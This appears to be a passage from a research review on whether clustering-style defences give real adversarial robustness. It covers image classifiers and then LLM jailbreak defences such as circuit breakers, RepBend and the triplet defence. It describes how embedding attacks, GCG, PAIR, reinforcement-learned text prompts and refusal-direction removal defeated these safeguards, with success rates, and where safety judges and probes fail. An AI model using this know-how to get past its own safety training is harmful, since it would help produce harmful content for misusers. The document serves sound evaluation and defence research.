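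The argument depends on its premise about λ, because a gap of 10 is wide enough if λ is 4 but too narrow if λ is 6. The loss widens the gap but has no term that limits λ or the network's Lipschitz constant, so training could increase both the gap and λ without ever meeting the condition.

The first experiments still looked good. When the strongest attack could change each colour value by up to 0.03 of its range, slightly less than 8/255, an ordinary network classified 0.01% of images correctly. The clustered network classified 27.2% correctly, and adding adversarial training raised this to 46.7%. Mustafa and colleagues also tested for *gradient masking*. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect a loss. A defence that masks the gradient makes damaging changes harder to find without making them rarer. The clustered network passed the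 usual checks: attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, attackers with full access beat those without, and larger changes did more damage. An attack that also targeted the clustering loss lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points, to 27.09%.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the class centres before training. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss is half the squared distance from an image's representation to the centre of its class, μ_y:

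loss = ½|*h* − μ_y|²

All the centres have the same length (10 in the main experiments), and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. For ten classes, this gives the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse, with every pair about 14.9 units apart. Training can't move the centres, so it can only lower the loss by making each class more compact.

Earlier theory had suggested that a robust classifier needs far more training examples than a merely accurate one. Pang and colleagues had no extra images, but they could pack the representations of the existing ones more densely, and they expected this to give each representation enough neighbours for robust learning. It is doubtful that neighbours in representation space can substitute for extra images, because packing 5,000 pictures of cats more tightly gives the network no information about where an altered picture of a cat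 will fall in that space.

Under a 50-step attack, their network had a robust accuracy of 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary network. It was almost as accurate on unaltered images (92.7% versus 92.9%). With randomly placed centres instead of evenly spaced ones, robust accuracy was 18.4%, so most of the gain seemed to come from compactness and the rest from even spacing.

### A triplet loss for altered images

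Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacked images in an ordinary network moved to the middle of the wrong class, much like the "cluster leaping" that Su and colleagues later measured. Adversarial training kept some of them out, but most still lay inside the wrong class.

Mao and colleagues therefore added a triplet loss to adversarial training. It pulls the representation of an altered image (the anchor) toward that of a clean image of the same true class (the positive), and away from that of the nearest clean image from another class in the current batch (the negative). This clusters the representations that attacks produce, whereas the two losses above can work on clean images alone.

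Against the strongest attack tested, adversarial training alone kept 45.21% accuracy and the triplet version kept 50.03%. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when the negative was chosen at random instead of being the nearest one, which gave 45.55%. The random-negative version was also less accurate on clean images (81.02% against 86.21%), so it may have been a worse network in general. It had looked better under a weaker attack, where it kept 49.94%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the full method improved robust accuracy only from 19.25% to 20.47%.

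The geometry changed less than one might expect from the accuracy. For attacked images that still fooled the network, Mao and colleagues measured the average distance to clean images of the wrong class and divided it by the average distance between those clean images. A ratio of 1 means that the attacked images are, on average, about as close to the clean images as the clean images are to each other. The ratio was 1.053 with adversarial training and 1.093 with the triplet loss. With much larger changes, of up to 25/255, it was 1.007 with adversarial training and 1.390 with the triplet loss. The triplet loss also made attacked images easier to detect as outliers, though these attacks were not designed to evade a detector.

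### What survived a retest

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It is a set of four attacks that use the same settings for every network. Two follow the gradients of different losses, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one searches at random using only the network's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. They tested 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

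The table shows the results for the three defences above and for a standard adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 method the others built on.

| Defence | Network | Reported robust accuracy | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | ResNet110 | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Fixed centres | ResNet110 | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Fixed centres with adversarial training | ResNet32 | 55.0% | 43.48% |
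| Triplet loss with adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Adversarial training alone | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Under these attacks, the prototype network and the network with fixed centres alone were no more robust than an undefended one. Croce and Hein don't say whether the prototype network had also had adversarial training. If it had, the result is even stronger evidence against the clustering loss.

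Croce and Hein broke the prototype network without using any knowledge of its clusters. Mustafa and colleagues had run their main attack for 10 steps. Croce and Hein ran the same general kind of attack for 100 steps, from several starting points, and robust accuracy fell to between 4% and 17%, depending on the settings. The network had passed the checks for gradient masking because those checks compare attacks with one another, and attacks that all stop too early can still rank in the expected order.

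The triplet loss result is the best evidence in the table that clustering can help. It beat plain adversarial training by 3.4 points on the same network design, compared with 3.0 points in the reported figures. But each row describes a single trained network, so some of the difference could come from chance or other details of training.

The evidence is less clear on whether the fixed centres added anything to adversarial training. The network that combined the two scored slightly below the one with adversarial training alone, but it was also much smaller. Pang and colleagues had compared two networks of the same size and found a gain of 1.1 points, from 53.9% to 55.0%. Croce and Hein's retest lowered the score of the network with fixed centres by 11.5 points. They did not retest its counterpart, so the original gain could easily have come from weak attacks.

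For language models, these results support Simko and colleagues' triplet defence more strongly with adversarial training than without it. The comparison is imperfect because Mao and colleagues altered actual images, while Simko and colleagues alter states that may not correspond to any prompt.

### How compact clusters hid the gradient

One of AutoAttack's four attacks barely affected the network with fixed centres. Used alone, it left robust accuracy at 89.48%, close to the 93.52% on clean images, while another attack reduced it to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to the network's scores, which are based on distances to the class centres. The highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A gap of roughly this size is expected because the centres are about 14.9 units apart, which gives a squared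 distance of about 222.

A network turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With scores of 0 and −200, the wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format that networks normally use, so the computer rounds it to 0. The standard attack follows the gradient of the ordinary classification loss, which is:

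(*p*_y − 1)∇*s*_y + sum over the other classes *c* of *p*_c∇*s*_c

Here *s*_c is the score for class *c*, *p*_c is its probability, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the image. If *p*_y is 1 and every other probability is 0, the expression is 0 and the attack has no direction to follow. The network may still be very sensitive to small changes in the image, but the attack can no longer detect this sensitivity from the gradient of this loss.

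The clustering was partly responsible for this, because compact, distant classes make the gap between the best score and the rest very large on clean images, which can disable the most common attack. The separation that makes a clustering defence's plots look tidy can therefore also make the defence look robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that rescaling the scores, which changes none of the network's labels, reduced measured accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Real robustness wouldn't depend on the scale of the scores. With an attack loss better suited to the defence, they brought accuracy below 0.5% for changes of up to 0.031, or about 8/255.

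Adversarial training did not remove the problem entirely. The adversarially trained network with fixed centres kept 57.07% accuracy under the attack based on the ordinary classification loss, but 43.50% under the best single attack. On Madry and colleagues' network, the results of the same two attacks differed by only about half a percentage point. A large gap between attacks' results is a warning that at least one attack failed to search properly.

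Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper didn't analyse adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues do describe adaptive tests in it. The attack in those tests used the defence's own distance-based loss, and they reported 24.8% robust accuracy under one of them. The attack that later succeeded used a very similar loss but searched more thoroughly. Knowing the defence was not enough in the first tests, so readers can infer little about how thorough a test was from its being called "adaptive".

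### Matching and retrieval

Some image systems are designed to cluster images. Face verification, product search and some phishing detectors use metric learning, which trains a network to turn each image into an embedding, a representation meant for measuring similarity. The system then gives a new image the label of the nearest reference image, so it can handle people or products absent from training as long as someone supplies a reference.

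An attack on such a matching system targets the distances between embeddings. The trained weights fix a classifier's decision boundary, but a matching system's boundary also depends on which reference images are present. Suppose a photograph's embedding lies at 1 on a line, with the correct person's reference at 0 and a stranger's at 4. The embedding has to move 1 unit, to 2, before the two references are equally close. If the operator adds another stranger's reference at 2.5, the embedding has to move only 0.25 to be as close to it as to the correct one. The representation margin has shrunk to a quarter of its size, although neither the network nor the photograph has changed.

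This dependence also complicates adversarial training. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that an ordinary classification loss depends on one image and its label, while a metric loss also depends on the other images in the batch. Altering all the images at once would take too much computation, so they altered only one member of each pair or triplet. They chose the positive because altered images that come too close to the negatives can make training unstable.

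Panum and colleagues tested networks on photographs of birds and cars, product images from eBay, and screenshots of websites. For the birds, cars and products, half the classes were used only for testing. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 1% of its range, less than a third of the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests. The table gives the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the correct class, for networks trained with a contrastive loss on pairs of images.

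| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| Website screenshots | 78.2% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 56.7% |

The ordinary networks grouped new species of bird and new models of car fairly well, but tiny changes to the images ruined the matches. Handling unfamiliar classes evidently does not make a network able to withstand an attacker. Adversarial training helped on every collection and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, but attacks still removed about two-thirds of the correct matches for birds. A triplet loss gave no better protection. For products, the adversarially trained triplet network scored 39.3% under attack, compared with 53.6% for the contrastive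 one. The attacks ran for only five steps, so longer ones might lower all these scores.

Adversarial training probably worked by making the embedding less sensitive to the input. Panum and colleagues suspected that it lowers the Lipschitz constant. They trained two networks with two-dimensional embeddings on artificial data, and attacked inputs moved much less in the adversarially trained one. Mustafa and colleagues had assumed in their proposition that this movement was small enough.

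#### When the attacker controls both images

Some systems have no labelled references and group images only by the distances between their embeddings. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, argues that these systems are harder to defend than those that compare each image with a fixed reference. An attacker may be able to alter both of the images being compared, instead of only one. If an allowed change can move an embedding by up to 1 unit, the distance between two altered images can change by up to 2 units, compared with 1 unit when the reference is fixed.

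Ke trained networks on the same bird photographs and allowed changes of up to 8/255. The attack reduced the share of images with a correct nearest neighbour from 53.27% to 7.16%. Adversarial training raised the share under attack to 17.98%, and a group of adversarially trained networks, each trained with a different part of the data left out, reached 24.02%.

The quality of the clusters recovered much less. The ordinary network's F1 score, which combines the share of true matches a system finds with the share of its proposed matches that are right, fell from 22.73% to 1.73%. Adversarial training brought it to 3.58% and the group of networks to 4.84%, so a few correct neighbours are evidently not enough to rebuild a cluster.

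Even the gain from using several networks may be overstated. Ke combined the networks' answers by a vote, partly because averaging might have helped an attacker. A vote has no useful gradient, and all the tests used one gradient-based attack. Given the earlier results with fixed centres, an attack that doesn't need gradients would be an obvious further test.

A harm detector with stored prototypes, like the one Qiu and Li built for jailbreaks, is easier to defend than a service that looked for misuse by grouping its users' unlabelled prompts would be. An attacker writes the prompt that the detector checks, but the developers choose the prototypes and can keep them fixed. With the grouping service, an attacker could submit many of the prompts being compared.

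### Image defences in 2026

Adversarial training is still the main defence for image classifiers. In 2020, Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks all used some form of it. The best CIFAR-10 network in their tests had 59.53% robust accuracy, helped by extra unlabelled training images. Larger networks and more data have raised scores since then. In 2025, Ke described adversarial training as better than other kinds of defence for classifiers and built on it to defend embeddings.

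Researchers are still looking for a geometry that would protect classifiers better, such as the block-diagonal arrangement that *CCAR* proposed in 2026. These proposals face a stricter standard of evidence than the losses of 2019 did. AutoAttack, which is automated, is meant as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues showed why defences need further testing when they got past all 13 published defences they studied, nearly all of which had already faced some form of adaptive attack. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that researchers have to design adaptive attacks for each defence by hand. Mao and colleagues' triplet loss, with its gain of 3.4 points, has passed only the automated test.

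## Do clustered language models withstand attacks designed against them?

Circuit breakers do not withstand attacks designed against them. One team broke them on every request it tried in 2024 with an embedding attack, and another did the same in 2025 with ordinary text. RepBend and the triplet defence have better records, but fewer researchers have attacked them, and mostly with weaker methods. All three usually make a model much harder to break with off-the-shelf attacks that search for odd strings of text.

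### The original circuit-breaker results

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and tested both on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judge. They sent the requests unaltered and under nine kinds of attack, and checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The table gives some of the attack success rates (ASRs). GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens to add to a request. In PAIR, a second language model rewords the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

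| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Refusal suppressed inside the model | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
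| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The defence cost little in ordinary use. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, fell by less than 0.1 for both models.

Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG. It did better than circuit breakers on GCG (7.8% versus 11.2%) but much worse on most other attacks, and averaged 31.7%. This supports their argument that training on harmful answers covers more attacks than training on one kind of attack. However, they used stored attack prompts from HarmBench to help choose their training settings, and they claimed robustness only for conversations with a single request and answer.

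In a separate comparison, Zou and colleagues left the model unchanged and attached a probe that read its representations at every token of the answer. Over five of the ten settings, a small neural-network probe reduced the average ASR to 14.3% for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama 3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for circuit breakers. The probe did slightly better than circuit breakers on the embedding attack against Mistral (13.0% versus 15.7%). Zou and colleagues point out that these attackers did not know about the probe, so its results are probably too good. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how optimised inputs have defeated detectors that read a model's internal states.

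### A stronger embedding attack

The results for the embedding attack were the most surprising, because this attack can move the token vectors any distance. A wide input margin forces an attacker to make a larger change, which doesn't stop an attack with no size limit. A model can resist such an attack only if almost no setting of the vectors leads to a harmful answer. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the attack's search was poor, since unlimited attacks of this kind normally succeed every time in other fields.

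They retested the two published models with the original test code and the HarmBench judge. They improved the search, then also checked 20 answers for each request instead of one, counting the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
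| Better search, 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning, so the original figures depended on a weak attack, much like the first results for clustered image classifiers.

The last row may overstate the attack's success, because checking more answers gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, independently of each other, the chance of it flagging at least one of 20 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Schwinn and Geisler therefore read a random sample of 20 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and found one mistake, on a request where other answers had succeeded. Among 20 answers labelled harmless, they found three that were harmful. These checks make it unlikely that wrongly flagged answers explain the jump to 100%, but they don't show how useful the harmful answers were.

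Schwinn and Geisler themselves raise two points in defence of circuit breakers. The first is that the same attack also succeeded every time against Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers, so the vulnerability isn't unique to this defence. But the original claim was that circuit breakers were an exception to this vulnerability, and the retest removes the evidence for that. A 100% success rate against every model also leaves it unclear whether circuit breakers made the attack slower or the answers worse.

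Anyone can download the weights of Mistral and Llama 3, and protecting downloaded models is one of the main reasons to build a defence into the weights. Embedding attacks therefore matter, even if the other reply is right that they pose no threat to a hosted service because they need the model's weights. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Wertheizer and colleagues cite it as showing that embedding attacks get around all defences based on representations, but circuit breakers were the only such defence tested.

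### Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defence compared

Simko and colleagues ran three attacks on the published Llama 3 8B versions of circuit breakers and RepBend and on their own two triplet models. The first, GCG, is designed to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. The second, REINFORCE-GCG, extends GCG by using a judge's verdicts on the model's answers to guide the search. The third is the embedding attack with six settings described in the first section. The table gives the ASR according to the HarmBench judge (HB) and StrongREJECT (SR), a judge that scores how harmful an answer is.

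| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG, HB | REINFORCE-GCG, SR | GCG, HB | GCG, SR | Embedding, HB | Embedding, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.50% | 40.00% | 31.25% | 18.75% | 100% | 90.24% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75% | 3.75% | 2.86% | 1.43% | 90.24% | 29.27% |
| RepBend | 11.25% | 6.25% | 2.86% | 0% | 73.17% | 39.02% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.75% | 2.50% | 0% | 0% | 75.61% | 4.88% |

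The triplet models did best against every attack, but the samples were small. Simko and colleagues used 80 requests for the text attacks because each REINFORCE-GCG attack took about two hours on a GPU. No successes in 80 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 4%. The GCG percentages for circuit breakers and RepBend are multiples of 1/70, so ten requests seem to be missing from those results.

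The embedding attack covered 41 requests. According to StrongREJECT, it succeeded on 12 against circuit breakers, 16 against RepBend, 5 against the triplet defence and 2 against the version with hard negatives. The difference between 12 and 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 5 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

Which defence looked stronger depended on the attack settings. With one setting, the embedding attack succeeded on 12% of requests against circuit breakers and 2% against RepBend. With another, it succeeded on 2% against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend. Unlike circuit breakers and the triplet models, RepBend also became much less accurate on school mathematics problems, falling from 75% to 49%, and some of its solutions broke down into meaningless syllables.

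On Mistral 7B, Simko and colleagues report results only for the embedding attack, and the triplet defence's advantage over circuit breakers nearly disappears. StrongREJECT scored 14 of 41 attempts as successful against the triplet defence and 17 against circuit breakers. The HarmBench judge reversed the order, with 40 and 35. Simko and colleagues reused the settings they chose for Llama 3, so some of the weakness may come from poor tuning, but a defence that needs new settings for every model is harder to rely on.

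### Why one judge finds 90% and another 29%

The embedding attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 37 of 41 requests according to the HarmBench judge and on 12 according to StrongREJECT. The results probably differ because some answers open with apparent compliance and then degenerate into nonsense, which the HarmBench judge tends to count as a success and StrongREJECT does not. Such answers can arise because the attack pushes the model to begin with a cooperative phrase and can stop once it gets one, and circuit breakers then disrupt the model as it goes on to write harmful content.

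The figures for the undefended model fit this explanation. That model doesn't break down partway through an answer, and the judges disagreed by only 4 of its 41 requests, compared with 25 for circuit breakers. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found a similar pattern more widely. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates than the HarmBench judge, and the gap varied with the model and the attack, so changing the judge could change which defence appeared stronger.

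For most kinds of misuse, the StrongREJECT figure matters more, because someone who asks for instructions gains nothing from a polite opening followed by repeated syllables. The higher figure suggests that the attack got past the model's refusal on 37 requests and that the later disruption spoiled most of the answers. For harms that need only a sentence, such as a threat or an insult, the disruption may come too late.

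The 29% figure may also underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. The attack targeted the opening of the answer and didn't select for vectors that would also keep the rest coherent. An attacker who wanted usable instructions could keep searching and select for coherent answers.

Neither judge is a reliable substitute for a person. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the HarmBench judge matched the reference labels on 78.3% of 300 examples. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers agreed with only 1,437 of StrongREJECT's 6,642 harmful verdicts, even though they counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply but gave instructions that would have failed. Many of those answers came from attacks that generate thousands of candidates, so the error rate may not carry over to Simko and colleagues' test. Still, small differences in StrongREJECT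 scores deserve little weight.

### Does the separation term help?

Simko and colleagues trained versions of the triplet defence without some parts of the loss, which help to answer this question. All of them used the same data and base model, Llama 3 8B. The table gives the number of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Harmful states pulled together | Benign states pushed from harmful centre | Hard negatives | Embedding, SR (of 41) | Embedding, HB (of 41) | GCG, HB (of 70) |
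|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 9 | 38 | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 31 | 0 |

Pulling the harmful representations together seems to have helped most. It lowered the count in all three columns, including from 9 to 3 for the embedding attack scored by StrongREJECT. With so few requests, even that drop could be chance, but the agreement across attacks and judges makes a real effect more believable.

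Adding the term that separates benign from harmful representations made little overall difference. The model did slightly worse on the embedding attack, as scored by StrongREJECT, and better on GCG by one request. Simko and colleagues conclude that the term is important, partly because the full version treated reformatted requests a little more consistently, but the attack results only weakly support that conclusion.

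One explanation is that the rest of the loss already separates harmful representations from benign ones. It moves the harmful ones far from their old positions while holding the benign ones in place, so the two groups may end up far apart even without a term for separating them. Simko and colleagues don't report the distance between the groups for each version, which would show whether this explanation is right.

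The comparison also changes more than the separation. In the full loss, the benign term drops to 0 once a benign text is far enough from the harmful centre, and then stops holding that text in place. Without the separation, the term never reaches 0, so it holds benign text in place throughout training. Removing the separation therefore also strengthened the hold on benign text, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out.

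Simko and colleagues describe the version with hard negatives as the best, and it had the lowest StrongREJECT count on the embedding attack. It should help most against that attack, since its training examples come from altered internal states. The advantage didn't extend to text attacks. According to StrongREJECT, REINFORCE-GCG succeeded on 2 of 80 requests against this version and on none against the version without hard negatives.

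### Attacks in ordinary text

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers can defeat circuit breakers without access to embeddings. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which proposed prompts and received a score for each. It reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The researchers checked by hand that their attacks had not merely fooled the scoring system.

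This shows that an attacker doesn't need the weights to break the defence. The successful prompts are text that anyone could type, so a hosted model with circuit breakers would also be vulnerable, at least to an attacker who could make enough attempts without being noticed. It also contradicts the hope that circuit breakers would work regardless of the method of attack. If every harmful answer had to pass through states that the training had disrupted, rewording the prompt shouldn't have helped.

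Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences trained on known attacks, and argue that such training fails because the attacks are fixed in advance. This description fits circuit breakers only loosely, since they are trained on harmful answers. The paper recommends generating new attacks against the current model throughout training, and notes that only this kind of adversarial training has given image models real robustness. The triplet defence with hard negatives does something similar with internal states. Nasr and colleagues didn't test it or RepBend, so their results don't show whether either would have withstood their attacks.

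The researchers put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. This is the right standard for a claim that a defence is secure. But a defence can still be useful if it makes attacks take much more computing power, and a 100% success rate doesn't show whether circuit breakers did this. Participants in a red-teaming competition also outperformed an automated search on a selection of defences and tasks, collectively succeeding every time while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

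Longer conversations are another weak point, which matters because real users can send more than one message. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated multi-turn attacks succeeded about 54% of the time against models with circuit breakers. This doesn't contradict the results of Zou and colleagues, who had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

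### Retests in 2026

*Decoy Direction Optimization* compared the published Llama 3 8B versions of all four defended models in September 2026. Its main aim was to test attacks that suppress refusal by removing a direction from the model's internal states, which requires access to the weights. The figures are averages over three judges, except in the last row, which uses only one.

| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet | Triplet with hard negatives |
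|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| GCG | 27.7% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 22.2% |
| PAIR | 55.1% | 32.1% | 38.8% | 39.8% | 43.6% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.1% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| Refusal direction removed, adaptive (worst case) | not reported | 75% | 58% | not reported | not reported |

RepBend and the plain triplet defence again stopped nearly all GCG attacks. PAIR succeeded much more often, between 32% and 44% of the time against every defence. A GCG prompt typically contains a string of tokens that no person would write, whereas PAIR produces fluent requests with a different framing. The defences may have learned to handle the unusual states that GCG causes without learning to recognise a harmful request when it is framed plausibly.

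When the attack removed the refusal direction once, circuit breakers resisted it best and the plain triplet defence worst. Circuit breakers scatter harmful representations, while the triplet defence gathers them, which may make the difference between harmful and harmless inputs easier to find and remove. However, the models also differ in their training data and length of training. When the attack could keep adjusting to the defended model, its success rate rose from 1.1% to 75% for circuit breakers and from 4.8% to 58% for RepBend. The models could still hold a reasonable conversation afterwards, with MT-Bench scores of about 6.

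#### Results that don't agree

It is unclear why the triplet model with hard negatives did so poorly. It answered 25.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.8% for the undefended model, and GCG succeeded against it 22.2% of the time, whereas Simko and colleagues had recorded no successes. *Decoy Direction Optimization* does not explain these results. Training might have damaged the model's existing ability to refuse, or the judges might have counted broken text as harmful. Until someone resolves the conflict, only Simko and colleagues' small test supports the claim that hard negatives produce the best model.

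Circuit breakers have a similar outlier. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), Llama 3 gave safe answers to 84% of 100 GCG prompts without a defence but only 65% with circuit breakers. However, the paper relied on one automated judge and describes circuit breakers as moving harmful inputs to a refusal direction chosen in advance, which the published method doesn't do. Its result also conflicts with four other tests, in which GCG succeeded less than 4% of the time against circuit breakers on Llama 3.

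In one of those tests, Wertheizer and colleagues optimised GCG attacks directly against circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defence on Llama 3 and Mistral. The attacks succeeded on 0% to 5% of 100 requests, but several of the models had become much less usable. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3 produced garbled text 77% of the time with circuit breakers and 28% with the triplet defence, and Mistral did so 34% of the time with the triplet defence. The triplet version of Mistral also lost 32 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whereas Simko and colleagues' own Mistral model had lost almost nothing. This suggests that a copy of the defence trained with different settings can behave very differently from the original.

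*Decoy Direction Optimization* found the same sensitivity when it trained circuit breakers and RepBend on other models. Removing the refusal direction once from an undefended Mistral 7B gave an attack success rate of 86.3%. Circuit breakers reduced this to 35.2%, but RepBend only to 81.0%. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, RepBend reduced the rate from 66.5% to 5.5%, but circuit breakers only to 65.0%. The researchers tried only three to five settings for each combination and were promoting a rival defence, so a more patient developer might have done better. Still, neither method worked reliably on a new model without careful tuning.

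#### Embedding attacks on a newer defence

Wertheizer and colleagues also attacked their own defence, AnchorRep, on five models. They used five kinds of attack, each with full access to the defended model, and confirmed the successes by hand. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and attack and raised it in none. For example, it reduced the success rate of PAIR on Llama 3 by 50 percentage points.

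The embedding attack remained effective, especially on the two largest models (14 billion parameters each). It succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests to those models, only 4 to 8 points less than without the defence. Another attack, which rephrases requests in plain language, succeeded on 42% of requests to the defended Llama 3, down from 50% without the defence. Two years after Schwinn and Geisler's retest, moving harmful representations still gave little protection against an attacker who could edit the input vectors freely.

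## Does the clustering extend to new kinds of harmful input?

A detector can separate familiar inputs almost perfectly and still miss half of a new family of attacks. Suppose that, on the line joining the two class centres, benign prompts are centred at 0 and harmful ones at 6. Both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at the midpoint, 3. The detector misses a familiar harmful prompt only if it falls more than 3 standard deviations below the harmful centre, which happens 0.13% of the time. If a new kind of attack has the same spread but is centred at 3, perhaps because its wording is closer to that of ordinary requests, the detector misses 50% of it.

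Suppose developers train until both familiar classes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The boundary is then 6 standard deviations from each centre, so the miss rate on familiar attacks falls to about one in a billion. If this training doesn't move the new family, the detector still misses half of it. Moving the familiar centres further apart could make the detector miss more of the new family. If training pushes the familiar harmful centre from 6 to 12 and the boundary stays at the midpoint, the boundary moves to 6. A new family that remains at 3 is then 3 standard deviations on the wrong side of the boundary, and the detector misses 99.87% of it.

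A compact benign cluster gives developers some room to move the boundary. If the cluster's standard deviation is 0.5, they could lower the boundary from 3 to 1.5 and still flag only 0.13% of familiar benign prompts. They would then miss 6.7% of the new family. But the training methods described earlier don't aim for a compact benign cluster, and unfamiliar benign prompts may be more spread out than familiar ones.

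In a real model, training on familiar attacks may also move the representations of unfamiliar ones. How far it moves them has to be measured, and may differ between a new disguise for a familiar request and a new kind of harm.

### Probes that learned the wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how well probes carry over to unfamiliar prompts, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's representation of a prompt's last token and learned to classify the prompt as coming from either one collection of harmful questions or Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same two collections, every probe was more than 98% accurate.

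On other collections, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, by the paper's own summary. It fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, but by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other sets of harmful requests. The better of the two probes for Llama 3.1 8B recognised 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench. The better probe for the 70-billion-parameter version recognised 13.0% and 16.7%, so the larger model didn't help.

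The probes evidently labeled most of the new harmful requests benign rather than guessing. This may be partly because the harmful training sets consist largely of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do very well on its own test set but label harmful commands as benign.

Wang and colleagues ran several controls to test what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar collections, so high accuracy there doesn't require recognizing harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they had GPT-4o reword these harmless prompts to break the pattern. The table gives the probes'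 accuracy for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the benign training set.

| Model | Original prompts | Harmless, same pattern | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless prompts that kept the old pattern, but accepted most of them after rewording. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding words.

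The controls are strong evidence that the probes were not tracking harm, but weaker evidence that sentence pattern was the cue. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the harmless prompts must therefore have been rather strange, and rewording them would have removed the strangeness along with the pattern.

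A two-dimensional projection of the representations is consistent with this explanation. The harmless rewrites lay among the harmful originals, and prompts from unfamiliar datasets formed separate clusters. When a plot shows harmful and benign prompts in clearly separated clusters, the separation may partly reflect which dataset each prompt came from.

Each of these probes was trained on only one collection of harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. The models could evidently classify these prompts, so a probe trained on more varied data might do better.

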